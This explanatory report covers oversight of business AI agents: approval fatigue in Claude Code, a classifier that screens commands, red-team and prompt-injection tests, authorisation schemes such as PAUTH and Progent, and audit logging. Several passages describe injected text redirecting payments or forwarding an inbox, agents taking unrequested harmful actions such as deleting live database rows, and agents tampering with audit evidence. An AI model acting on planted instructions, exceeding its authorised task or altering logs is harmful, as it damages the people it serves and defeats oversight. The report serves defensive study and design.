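A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless and useful, a perfectly careful developer will also approve 97. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for routine commands, but it reads the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. It compares this rate with Claude Code's plan mode, in which Claude studies the task and proposes a plan of changes before editing the source code. Users reject 39% of those plans.

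The gap between 3% and 39% is less informative than it looks. A developer might reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach or because it leaves out a feature, but there is much less to disagree with in a command to run the tests. Still, the plan figure shows that Claude Code's users don't approve everything they're shown.

Plans are also easier to judge. An employee can quickly spot a problem in a plan to refund 14 customers and email each of them, whereas 28 separate prompts would show only one refund or email at a time. But approving a plan does not ensure the agent will follow it. In Claude Code, a developer who accepts a plan then chooses whether to review edits one by one or leave them to auto mode.

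### A planted command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic tested attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked in a purpose-built test environment, and partway through each session Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it measured. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved the prompt.

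The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the classifier stopped and how many only the tester stopped. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

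A company using only the classifier would have let through 116 dangerous commands. Adding human review of every command would have reduced that to 110, lowering the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. Human review alone would have missed 910.

The testers also caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to spot too, which makes a human a poor backup for it in this setting.

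The results also show approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether the planted command appeared at a random point in each tester's session. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the drop.

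Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, which is arguably more worrying than the decline. A company that cut its prompts from 60 a day to ten might therefore still get little protection if the remaining ten looked just as routine.

The study's testers had no database of their own to lose, so they had less reason to stop a delete command than someone who sees their own company's production system named in it. They also didn't know the code as well as a developer who works on it every day. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. Developers working on their own projects might well do better than 13.6%, but they would need six and a half times that rate to match the classifier.

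The experiment also doesn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The March test suggests that auto mode is far less strict than that, but it used an earlier version of the classifier and the work of Anthropic staff.

The classifier is probably better at catching clearly dangerous commands than ambiguous ones. Its 17% miss rate in March was measured on real cases, and in many of them the user had said something that sounded like permission. Outside researchers who tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks found a much higher miss rate.

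The biggest limit in applying these results to business agents is the kind of decision measured. How people respond to one dangerous command hidden among dozens of routine prompts is weak evidence of how a finance manager would handle one request a week to approve a contract, with the amount and the reason written out.

### Flagged sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only those from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

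At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These users were working on real projects, so the comparison avoids the experiment's main weakness. However, developers chose their own mode, and those who reviewed each step by hand may have been doing riskier work.

The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in every 1,000 manual sessions and three in every 1,000 in auto mode. Serious unrequested harm would have turned up in about 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the result. Anthropic does not publish how often it flagged each kind of session. The figures are encouraging for auto mode, but they don't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

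Two outside companies tested the classifier with deliberate attacks. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it again, including with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because these attacks were meant to find the classifier's weak points, 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

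Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance and shows very little about what the classifier adds.

### Which steps should still go to a person

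None of this evidence supports asking people to approve every step, but it is compatible with asking them to approve a few consequential ones. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

A person may know things that are not in the conversation or the agent's actions, which are all the classifier has to work from. For example, a customer may have phoned this morning to withdraw a complaint, or the legal department may have told everyone to stop deleting records. Unless somebody has mentioned this to Claude, only a colleague could catch the resulting mistake.

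Some decisions need authority as well as good judgement. A classifier could block the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example, but only someone with authority over spending can approve it.

The acceptable miss rate also depends on how much harm a miss can do. Missing one dangerous command in nine may be tolerable when the worst result is a damaged file that the developer can restore, but that rate is much too high for emails that contain customers' medical histories.

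People approved most of the dangerous commands in the experiment, so mandatory approval alone might protect nobody. Requests also have to be rare and readable. Each should state in ordinary language what will change, who will be affected and whether anyone can undo it. Ideally, it goes to someone who isn't in a hurry to finish the same task. The rejection rate for plans gives some reason to think this would work, but Anthropic's experiment did not test it.

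Suppose the furniture retailer's customer service agent takes 400 steps a day, and five of them are refunds. Asking staff to approve only the refunds, rather than every step, would cut their approval prompts from 400 a day to five. The classifier and the company's fixed limits would cover the other 395 steps.

The retailer could test whether the five approvals catch bad requests by occasionally adding a fake refund request that pays out nothing, much as companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff. If employees approve nine out of ten of these fake requests, the approval prompt needs to change or a different person needs to answer it.

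### Enterprise plans and business connectors

In August, auto mode was still optional for Enterprise customers and for companies that use Claude Code through a cloud provider. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan and provider when a developer opened a session in the terminal or in VS Code. Sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, started in Manual mode instead.

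An Enterprise administrator who read the August announcement but changed no settings may therefore already have developers in auto mode. Administrators can set another default or turn auto mode off, and can separately stop developers from skipping all checks. Companies that keep auto mode may need to configure the classifier to trust their internal services. By default, it trusts only the project folder and its linked code repositories, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, so it can block routine work elsewhere in the company.

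On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most other Claude apps the next week, on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for their organisations. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the period up to 30 November don't mention the change for any plan, so they don't show whether it has reached Enterprise. In Claude Science, auto mode has been on since October wherever it is available, and it lets the agent call connectors without stopping at every step.

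Companies can keep human approval for particular connector tools. If an organisation sets a tool to "ask", Claude Code sends the request straight to the user, bypassing the classifier. An administrator could use this setting for the Slack tool that sends messages and let searches run without a prompt. Anthropic notes that the setting applies only in sessions where Claude Code receives it, so the administrator should test it before relying on it.

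Auto mode also leaves the earlier approvals in place. In July, Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector gained tools that can send email and change files. Administrators must allow these tools in both Entra and Claude before employees can use them. Auto mode applies only after that, when Claude is about to send a particular email.

Anthropic's August figures cover only Claude Code, and the company has published no equivalent for email, tickets or customer records. The classifier's default rules cover some office risks, such as sending sensitive details to someone the user did not name, but most of the rules concern code repositories, cloud systems and credentials. A classifier that reliably stops a mass deletion might still let an agent give a customer the wrong discount, because that looks like ordinary work. Until there are figures for such errors, companies have good reason to set the tools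 that change customer records to ask for approval.

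## Permission for one task: the PAUTH proposal

Approval prompts and classifiers both screen an action just before the agent carries it out. In March 2026, researchers at the University of Washington, Ohio State University and Microsoft Research proposed deciding whether most actions are allowed earlier, when the employee makes the request. Their design, PAUTH (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), treats the request itself as the permission. If an employee asks an agent to pay Bob $100, the agent may make that payment and do nothing else.

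### What a scope leaves out

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mismatch between OAuth and ordinary requests. When a user asks an agent to pay a certain amount to a certain payee, the OAuth scope specifies only the kind of operation, such as sending payments. The bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, so even a very specific request leads to a general permission.

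Suppose an account manager at the furniture retailer asks the office assistant to email September's delivery report to Maria, a buyer at a hotel chain. The assistant needs one scope to read documents and another to send email. Those scopes would also let it send the report to a rival hotel, or send Maria the rival's prices, either today or next month. Google's `drive.file` scope would limit which documents the assistant could open but not who receives the email, much as Sentry's project limit restricts which errors an agent can read.

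More detailed scopes would only partly help. A bank could offer a scope for transfers up to $500, but it would need a separate one for every combination of payee and amount. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a permission include exact values. Sharma and colleagues object that somebody must know those values in advance and that each call would need its own permission, which amounts to approving every step. Such a permission also could not express "a quarter of my Citi balance", because nobody knows that figure until Citi reports the balance.

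The researchers distinguish authorisation from access control. Access control consists of standing limits for all tasks, usually set by administrators, such as a rule that no agent may pay more than $500 at a time. Authorisation determines what one agent may do for one person's task. If an employee asks an agent to pay $100, a payment of $499 would be within the limit but still wrong. PAUTH handles only authorisation, so a company would also keep its spending limits.

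### From a request to a rule

The paper's main example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, provided the balance is over $1,000. It works like this:

1. The user checks the text of the request and signs it, so the agent cannot change it. The agent sends the signed text to Citi and Chase.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The bank never runs the program.
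3. Ordinary software extracts the parts of the program that determine the calls to that bank. The researchers call this extract a natural language slice, after a technique for finding the lines of a program that affect one variable. Chase's slice describes a transfer to Citi for a quarter of the balance that Citi reports, on condition that the balance exceeds $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance, which matches Citi's slice. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records the figure and where it came from.
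5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000, divides by four, and compares the amount and payee with the call. Everything matches, so the payment goes through.

If planted text made the agent request $301 or name another payee, Chase would show the user that exact payment and ask whether to make it. PAUTH never refuses a call without asking. When the researchers write that it "blocks" a call, they mean that it asks the user whether to allow it.

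Only step 2 uses a language model, and that model has no access to web pages or other outside data, so text planted there cannot mislead it. If the model's program breaks the rules of the restricted language, the bank lets it try up to two more times. If all three attempts fail, the bank authorises nothing in advance, and every call leads to a question.

Envelopes handle values that a service supplies during the work, but not values that require interpretation. In another of the paper's examples, the user wants an email sent to the third address in a contacts file. The mail service cannot determine that address in advance, so its slice contains a placeholder that no address can match, and the user gets a question. The agent can avoid this by looking up the address and highlighting it in the request before the user signs.

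For the delivery report, the account manager could name the file and give Maria's address, and the mail service could check both. But if the assistant also wrote a covering note, no service could predict its wording. The account manager would have to approve the note, before signing or when the assistant tried to send it. PAUTH therefore looks better suited to payments and bookings than to correspondence, which companies often use agents to write.

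### A test with 100 tasks and 634 wrong calls

To evaluate PAUTH, the researchers adapted AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for testing how well agents resist prompt injection. Its tasks cover banking, Slack, travel and office work. The researchers added five shopping tasks in which an agent buys from a shop and pays through a bank. They tested the tasks in their original wording and in a refined version that supplied any missing details. They also created 634 calls that the tasks did not justify, by changing a payee or an amount, using an unnecessary tool, or skipping a condition such as a budget limit.

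| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without a question | Wrong calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Refined | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The results were the same in AgentDojo and in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. GPT-4.1 handled the translation in the main runs, and three other models also made no errors on the subsets they received. Two authors inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found them correct.

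The perfect score on refined tasks is better than a company should expect, because the researchers filled in the missing details themselves. For example, one original task asks the agent to check and update next month's rent payment, and the refined version adds that the rent should be 1,200. In practice, somebody has to find that figure before the user signs. The 71% is probably a better guide to ordinary requests, though AgentDojo deliberately uses indirect instructions to give attackers an opening, so real requests could be clearer.

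The 634 blocked calls are good evidence that the checks work when the translation is right. There were no translation errors to test, so the results are little evidence of what happens when the translation is wrong. All the services were mock-ups with invented data.

### What the guarantee assumes

PAUTH should stop even a fully compromised agent from redirecting a payment, provided several assumptions hold. The user must see the genuine request on screen, connections must be secure, each service must report its own data accurately, and each service's model must translate the request correctly. The user must also review every request carefully before signing it. Most testers in the Claude Code experiment were not that careful, although a single request, like a plan, may be easier to judge than many commands.

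The researchers also assume unambiguous requests and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that slicing can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request a broader slice than the user intended. The account manager might paste an email from Maria into the request without noticing a planted line that adds another recipient. Once they signed the text, PAUTH would treat that line as permission.

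Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors would nearly always lead to an extra question, because an incorrect rule is very unlikely to match an attacker's call by chance. This argument is convincing for attacks but less so for honest mistakes. If the assistant and the mail service use similar models, both could misread "September's report" the same way, and the wrong file would pass the check.

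PAUTH also reduces privacy, because a service must receive the request to check a call against it. The researchers' software sends the text of the request to every connected service. A company that connected an error tracker would therefore send requests about salaries or legal disputes to the tracker's vendor.

### Progent, MiniScope and newly acquired resources

Other proposals limit agents without requiring every service to interpret the request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a policy for the current task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers an agent's plan. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) deals with accounts, credentials and computers that an agent obtains while working.

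| Design | What it controls | Who writes the policy | When the user gets a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAUTH | Each call and its details | A language model at each service, from the signed request | At signing, and for any call that doesn't match |
| Progent | Each call and its details | A language model, from the request and later results; the company can add fixed rules | When an update would allow something new |
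| MiniScope | Which scopes the agent can use | Software, from the agent's plan and the service's published scopes | When the plan needs a scope that the user has not granted |
| Runtime admission | Whether the agent can use a newly acquired resource | Whoever issues the agent's original grant | No routine question; an unclear or excessive resource stays locked |

Progent can adjust its policy as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email contains a list of tasks, including posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account. Progent's model proposes adding the tools for this, and the update needs approval because it would allow new actions. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, Progent automatically restricts posting to that name.

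One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this misleads the model that writes the policy, adding permission to send email would again need approval. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether an update allows anything new, so the model cannot get an expansion accepted as a restriction.

The PAUTH paper classifies Progent as access control, which enforces rules written in advance. This description fits the fixed rules a company can add, but not the policy Progent derives from each task. The boundary between authorisation and access control is therefore less clear in practice than the paper suggests.

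MiniScope's permissions are coarser. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or always, as on a phone. But a scope for sending email covers every recipient, so it would not protect Maria's report. MiniScope may be more useful for checking connectors. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, had permission for 50 operations when narrower scopes covering 32 would have been enough. The companies may have changed these connectors since.

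Finding the smallest permission can also require human judgment. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its best answer is unique. If two sets of scopes are each enough and neither contains the other, somebody has to decide which access is less worrying.

Zhu and Wang's design matters most for agents that set up cloud services. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend $20 on a read-only computer. The order, payment and delivery are all correct, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential. The system keeps it in quarantine, uses the provider's records to determine what it can do, and activates it only if it falls within the original limits. In tests, the design allowed all 20 acceptable sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang chose these sequences themselves, and a real deployment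 would depend on providers supplying accurate records.

### Do narrower permissions mean fewer interruptions?

The PAUTH paper says that its method reduces the number of approvals. In the paper's test, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls, and 26 at least five. A user who approved each call would also have to check intermediate figures they never specified. PAUTH replaces these approvals and checks with one signed request, as long as the request is complete.

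PAUTH saves a lot of work for a company that now approves every call, but for one that has set its connector to "Always allow", it adds a signature to every task and further questions for some tasks. If the account manager made 20 requests a day, worded like AgentDojo's originals, about six would lead to at least one further question.

MiniScope's results suggest that narrower permissions can mean more interruptions. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, and 18% to 60% of them led to a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. When a language model simulated the user, MiniScope needed a quarter as many confirmations as a system that required confirmation for each operation separately. The researchers kept permissions fairly broad to limit interruptions.

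Progent did better, with only 6% of policy updates in AgentDojo needing approval, though the test setup allowed many harmless read-only tools from the start, which presumably kept the number down. The main tests assumed a user who approved every expansion, and the attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. It is encouraging that the protection did not depend on an attentive user, but these tests did not measure whether people can tell a necessary expansion from a malicious one.

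Some approval requests are unavoidable because an agent often cannot plan everything at the start. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited search first and asking for further access only once the agent has a plan. For example, the assistant could search the delivery folder and then ask once whether to send a particular file to Maria. They still consider reducing repeated approvals an open challenge.

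### When the derived policy is wrong

A policy that a model derives from a request can be too broad, too narrow or both. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) measured this for five systems, including Progent and Claude Code's auto mode. PAUTH was not among them, although all four PAUTH authors worked on *Ajar*. For 97 AgentDojo tasks, the team presented each system with calls that the task needed and calls that it did not. They gave the most weight to unnecessary calls that could do serious harm, such as sending money to a stranger.

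By this weighted measure, Progent allowed about 10% of the unnecessary calls when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its policies. It also refused about 10% of the calls that a typical task needed. In one task, the agent needed to change a rent payment to 1,200, but Progent would also have allowed it to change the payment to zero. Progent's policy tightens as a task proceeds, and the share of unnecessary calls it allowed fell to about 3% when the researchers counted calls at every stage. Agents completed as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it, so the refusals did not necessarily prevent them from finishing.

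Auto mode allowed about 30% of the unnecessary calls by the same measure. It refused at most 2.5% of a smaller set of legitimate calls, compared with 13% for Progent. Auto mode interfered less with the work than Progent but left more harmful actions open. The comparison is somewhat artificial because the researchers had to instruct Claude Code to attempt each call, and it did not always comply.

### What companies can use now

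For PAUTH to work end to end, the document store and the mail provider would each have to run a language model, keep rules for each task, and sign their results. The researchers' software can be added to an MCP server without changing its tools, and services can adopt it one at a time. The translation costs 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task at each service, so it would cost 1 to 19 cents per request for an assistant connected to five services.

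For services that don't adopt PAUTH, a company could run a proxy that checks each call before making it with an ordinary OAuth token. The protection would depend on the proxy, which would hold broad tokens for many employees, as Sentry's connector server does. Zhou and Zhang warn that limits on recipient and content can be lost when a system turns a policy into an ordinary credential, so the proxy would have to enforce those limits.

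PAUTH has so far run only against mock services. Shi and colleagues tested Progent with LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, but those tests don't show that businesses use it. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan writes that companies typically give an agent fixed credentials for every tool its role might need. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LlamaIndex, Stripe's toolkit for agents, and LangChain with its companion LangGraph. By default, they all restrict which tools an agent has, but none checks whether the details of each call are authorised.

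Some business products include parts of these ideas. Amazon's AgentCore applies rules written in a policy language called Cedar, and administrators can describe the rules in ordinary language. Okta's *Fewer tools, fewer tokens* describes a feature that shows an agent only the tools its current user may use. Both are closer to access control than to permission for one task. Auto mode takes the user's request into account but, like other action approvals, does not protect against a stolen token.

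In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform. They would limit the resources it can reach and reuse the company's existing access rules. The retailer could do something similar now by giving the assistant access only to the hotel's folder, restricting outgoing email to the hotel's domain, and asking the account manager to approve each message. The assistant could then no longer email the rival hotel, though it might still send Maria the wrong file from the folder.

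## The audit trail: what it must record and what companies can reconstruct

Even an agent with tight limits can send the wrong file or close the wrong ticket. The company then needs an audit trail, a record of who authorised the agent, what it did, where, and with what effect. Most business systems already keep logs designed for employees and ordinary programs, so the agent often doesn't appear in them.

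### One closed ticket, two log lines

Suppose Ana works in customer service at the furniture retailer. In ticket 4417, a hotel complains that two tables never arrived. Ana asks the office assistant to check the delivery receipt in the document store and close the ticket if the hotel received the tables. The assistant finds a signed receipt and closes the ticket. The next day the hotel calls to say that the receipt was for two chairs.

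If the assistant borrowed Ana's identity, the ticket tracker's log might contain this line:

`2026-11-12 10:42:07 | user: ana | action: close | ticket: 4417 | result: success`

The line would be identical if Ana had closed the ticket by hand. A tracker that names both of them would record this instead:

`2026-11-12 10:42:07 | user: ana | agent: office-assistant | action: close | ticket: 4417 | result: success`

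Only the second line shows that software closed the ticket and which of the retailer's three AI products did it. The retailer can also use it to find every other ticket the assistant closed. That is probably its most useful feature, because an assistant that misread one receipt may have misread others. With the first kind of log, the retailer would have to recheck every ticket Ana and her colleagues closed, and Ana might be blamed for a mistake she didn't make.

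The two arrangements are known technically as impersonation and delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) explains that under impersonation the receiving system cannot distinguish the agent from the user. Under delegation the agent keeps its own identity, and the token typically names both the user and the party acting for them. The standard does not require the authorisation server to issue such a token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds that agents often act indistinguishably from users and argues for delegation instead.

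An OAuth token normally belongs to a particular application, so the tracker could log the application's name even if the agent uses Ana's permissions. That would identify the product but not the task. A company can ask during the product review whether a tool logs the name.

A shared API key is worse than a borrowed identity, because the log may record only the key, not Ana or the assistant. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities.

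Standards for naming both an agent and whoever it acts for are still incomplete. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an April draft, notes that existing specifications contain the building blocks but no consistent way to represent this relationship across token types. A company with eight business systems can therefore expect some of them to name the agent and others to omit it.

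### What a usable record contains

Naming the agent still doesn't show what Ana asked for, which receipt the assistant read, or whether anyone approved the closure. OpenAI's security guide lists the minimum a company should collect. The table applies that list to ticket 4417 and adds the system most likely to hold each item.

| Field | For ticket 4417 | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating person | Ana | Identity provider |
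| Agent | The office assistant and its version | Agent product, or the identity provider if the agent has its own identity |
| Task | Close the ticket if the hotel received the tables | Agent product |
| Policy | The rule that lets the assistant close tickets | Whichever system enforced the rule |
| Tool and destination | The tool for closing tickets, used on the retailer's tracker | Connector or gateway |
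| Approvals | Ana's yes, or the setting that made it unnecessary | Agent product |
| Result | Ticket 4417 changed from open to closed | Ticket tracker |
| Link to other logs | One task number that appears in every record | All of them |

The agent product can also record the result of an action, but only as reported in the reply it received. If another rule in the tracker reopened the ticket a minute later, only the tracker's log would show it. For important changes, the retailer should check the result in the system where the change happened.

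The link is likely to be the hardest field to get, because every system has to store the same number. Without the link, an investigator has to match records by time. That may work for a single ticket at 10:42, but not if Ana was closing tickets herself while the assistant worked through others.

The record should also include refused actions. OpenAI wants responders to be able to tell whether an unsafe attempt succeeded or was blocked by a control. OpenAI also lists tampering with audit evidence among the failures companies should test for. An agent that can edit files on a laptop might change a log stored there, so the log should be kept on a system the agent cannot write to.

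### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

Stopping a task and revoking the assistant's credentials are separate steps, and an incident usually requires both. Suppose the retailer discovers the error while the assistant is still working through 60 similar tickets. If an administrator only stops the task, the tracker will still accept the assistant's token.

If the administrator only revokes the token, the tracker may still finish a bulk request to close the remaining tickets. The assistant also keeps the text of any receipts it has read and could email it through a different connector. After taking both steps, the retailer has to check the tracker for changes that went through.

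In Entra, an agent can have its own user account. According to Microsoft, this account stays in the directory after an administrator deletes the agent's identity. It can no longer sign in, but Entra doesn't show it as disabled, so someone has to find it and delete it by hand.

### The risk of storing whole conversations

An investigator would learn most from the full text of Ana's request and everything the assistant read. If she wrote only "close 4417", the mistake was partly hers, but if she told the assistant to check for two tables, it ignored a clear condition. The full text could also reveal an instruction planted in a customer's document.

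But the same text might include the hotel manager's phone number, a signature and details of other orders. Storing it in a log creates a second copy, which different people can read and may outlast the original. If the hotel asks the retailer to delete its data, removing the receipt from the document store will leave the copy in the log.

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, for example, warns that nothing masks credentials or personal data in Claude's transcripts. Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' computers for six years by default, and customers cannot delete individual ones through the interface that retrieves them. Customers can set a shorter retention period, which hides older activity immediately, but Anthropic still stores each message for the period that applied when it captured the message.

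OpenAI recommends keeping the references and decisions needed to review an action, and as little of the content as possible. For ticket 4417, the retailer could log the receipt's document number and version without its text. The version matters because somebody might edit the receipt later. If the document store keeps old versions, the retailer could then find out what the assistant read, but not exactly what Ana asked. A reasonable compromise is to keep references for years and conversations for a few months, and to let only a few investigators read the conversations.

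Even a log that omits conversations can reveal sensitive information. According to Anthropic, the activity records that companies can stream from Cowork, its agent for office work, include the paths of folders that employees connect. A folder name such as "Redundancies 2027" could suggest that a company is planning layoffs.

### What Claude's records cover

Anthropic offers Enterprise customers four overlapping records of how employees use Claude.

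| Record | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log export | Sign-ins, invitations, and changes to chats, files and projects, without their content | Covers the past 180 days |
| Activity Feed | Who did what and when, including administrators' actions, without prompts or replies | Six years |
| Session transcripts | Prompts, replies, tool calls and their results | Six years by default on employees' computers; no default limit in the cloud |
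| OpenTelemetry stream | Tool calls, approval decisions, errors and costs | As long as the company chooses to store it |

Companies retrieve the Activity Feed and the transcripts through the Compliance API, an interface for auditors and security teams. OpenTelemetry is a common format for sending activity records to a company's own monitoring system.

For Ana's ticket, the retailer would need two of the four: the transcript, which would contain her request and the call that closed the ticket, and the OpenTelemetry stream, which would show how that call was approved. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, the stream shows whether each action was approved manually or automatically, and a shared user identifier links it to the Compliance API. In Cowork, all the events that follow from one prompt also carry the same prompt number, but the ticket tracker's log would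 contain that number only if the connector passed it on.

The transcript might still lack the evidence the retailer needs. If Claude received the receipt as a PDF or an image, the transcript would contain only a placeholder, and the retailer would have to open the original to see that it was for chairs. Transcripts also leave out Claude's reasoning and the descriptions of its tools. For sessions on an employee's computer, they show what Claude received and returned, but not necessarily everything that happened on the machine. If Claude starts a program, for example, the transcript will include the command and any output it returned, but not every file the program touched. Companies can fill some of this gap by running their own security sensor inside Cowork's virtual machine, a feature Anthropic still offers in beta.

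Claude's records identify the agent only for some sessions. An ordinary Cowork session in the cloud belongs to the employee, and its agent field is empty. A scheduled task belongs to an agent, and a separate field records the person who started it. An investigator who filters the list of cloud sessions by an employee's name will miss the scheduled tasks that employee started, because the filter checks only the session's owner. The record of a scheduled run also doesn't include the task's name.

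Coverage also depends on how employees access Claude. The Compliance API has no transcripts of Claude Code sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, go through another cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, or use an API key. A developer could therefore do similar work in two sessions and the API would have a full transcript of only one.

A company has to enable the Compliance API before an incident for the API to record it. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* explains that the Activity Feed starts no earlier than the day a company first enables the API, apart from certain records of Anthropic's own access. Transcripts also exclude sessions that ended before capture began.

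In March 2026, Anthropic was still advising companies that need audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work, because Cowork activity did not appear in its audit logs, Compliance API or data exports. Anthropic has since added Cowork to the Compliance API.

### What Microsoft 365 Copilot's records cover

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. If a company has auditing switched on, Microsoft automatically creates a record when an employee uses Copilot. The record can include:

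- the employee, the time and the application where the exchange took place
- the agent's name, identifier and version, if the employee used a particular agent
- each file, email or other item that Copilot accessed, and whether it read, created or modified the item
- the item's sensitivity label, which shows how confidential the company considers it
- any policy that blocked or restricted access, and whether the action succeeded
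- whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in the item

If Ana had used Copilot to read the receipt, this record would identify the receipt and its confidentiality label, and show whether Microsoft had found a planted instruction in it. The record would also include identifiers for her request and Copilot's reply, but not their text. Microsoft directs investigators who need the text to its eDiscovery tools, which companies use to find evidence for legal cases.

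This is closer to OpenAI's advice than Claude's transcripts are, because an administrator can check which files Copilot opened without reading anyone's conversation. But Microsoft's list of common fields doesn't include one for an employee's approval of an action. A company would need another source for the approval, and would still need the ticket tracker's log to confirm that the ticket had closed.

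The records may not last long enough. *Copilot Interaction Audit Logging (Purview Unified Audit Log)*, an independent guide by judeper, says that even Microsoft's premium auditing keeps Copilot interactions for only 180 days by default, although it keeps email and document records for a year. An investigator studying an incident from eight months ago might find a record that the receipt was opened, but no record of the Copilot exchange that led to it. A company can prevent this by creating a retention policy that keeps Copilot records longer.

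Office 365 for IT Pros reports that Copilot's audit records once lacked some information about the files it had used, and that Microsoft fixed this after someone reported it.

Entra keeps separate logs of sign-ins and of changes to accounts and applications. Microsoft's documentation is confusing about how agents appear in them. Its FAQ says the audit logs do not distinguish agents by default, and that an action by an agent's user account appears as a user's action. But another Microsoft page describes an `agentType` field that marks whether an agent initiated or performed an action. Entra probably files agents among users and applications, so investigators would have to check `agentType` to find them. Software that retrieves these records also has to send a special setting to receive some of the field's values, including the one for agents with user accounts. Before an emergency, a company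 should test whether it can find a known agent's actions in the logs.

### How many companies can reconstruct an agent's work

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies would struggle to produce a complete record. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm unrelated to the EMA sign-on extension, conducted the first for Cequence Security, which sells products for controlling agents. According to Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the research firm surveyed 202 IT and security leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

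SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 46% in that survey could not "easily and completely" produce an audit trail of everything a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days. That figure presumably includes companies that could assemble the trail after a week of matching timestamps, and it may include some that had only begun to evaluate agents, so it is not the share of companies with no records.

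In the same survey, 94% of respondents were at least moderately confident that their agents did not have too much access, but only 32.7% said they gave agents least-privilege access. So at least 61% were confident without following least privilege. Some of them may have had good reason to be, for example if their agents read only public documents. But a company can't easily know that its agents have the right amount of access if it has never worked out what they need. The survey also found that 47% of respondents could not reliably list all their agents.

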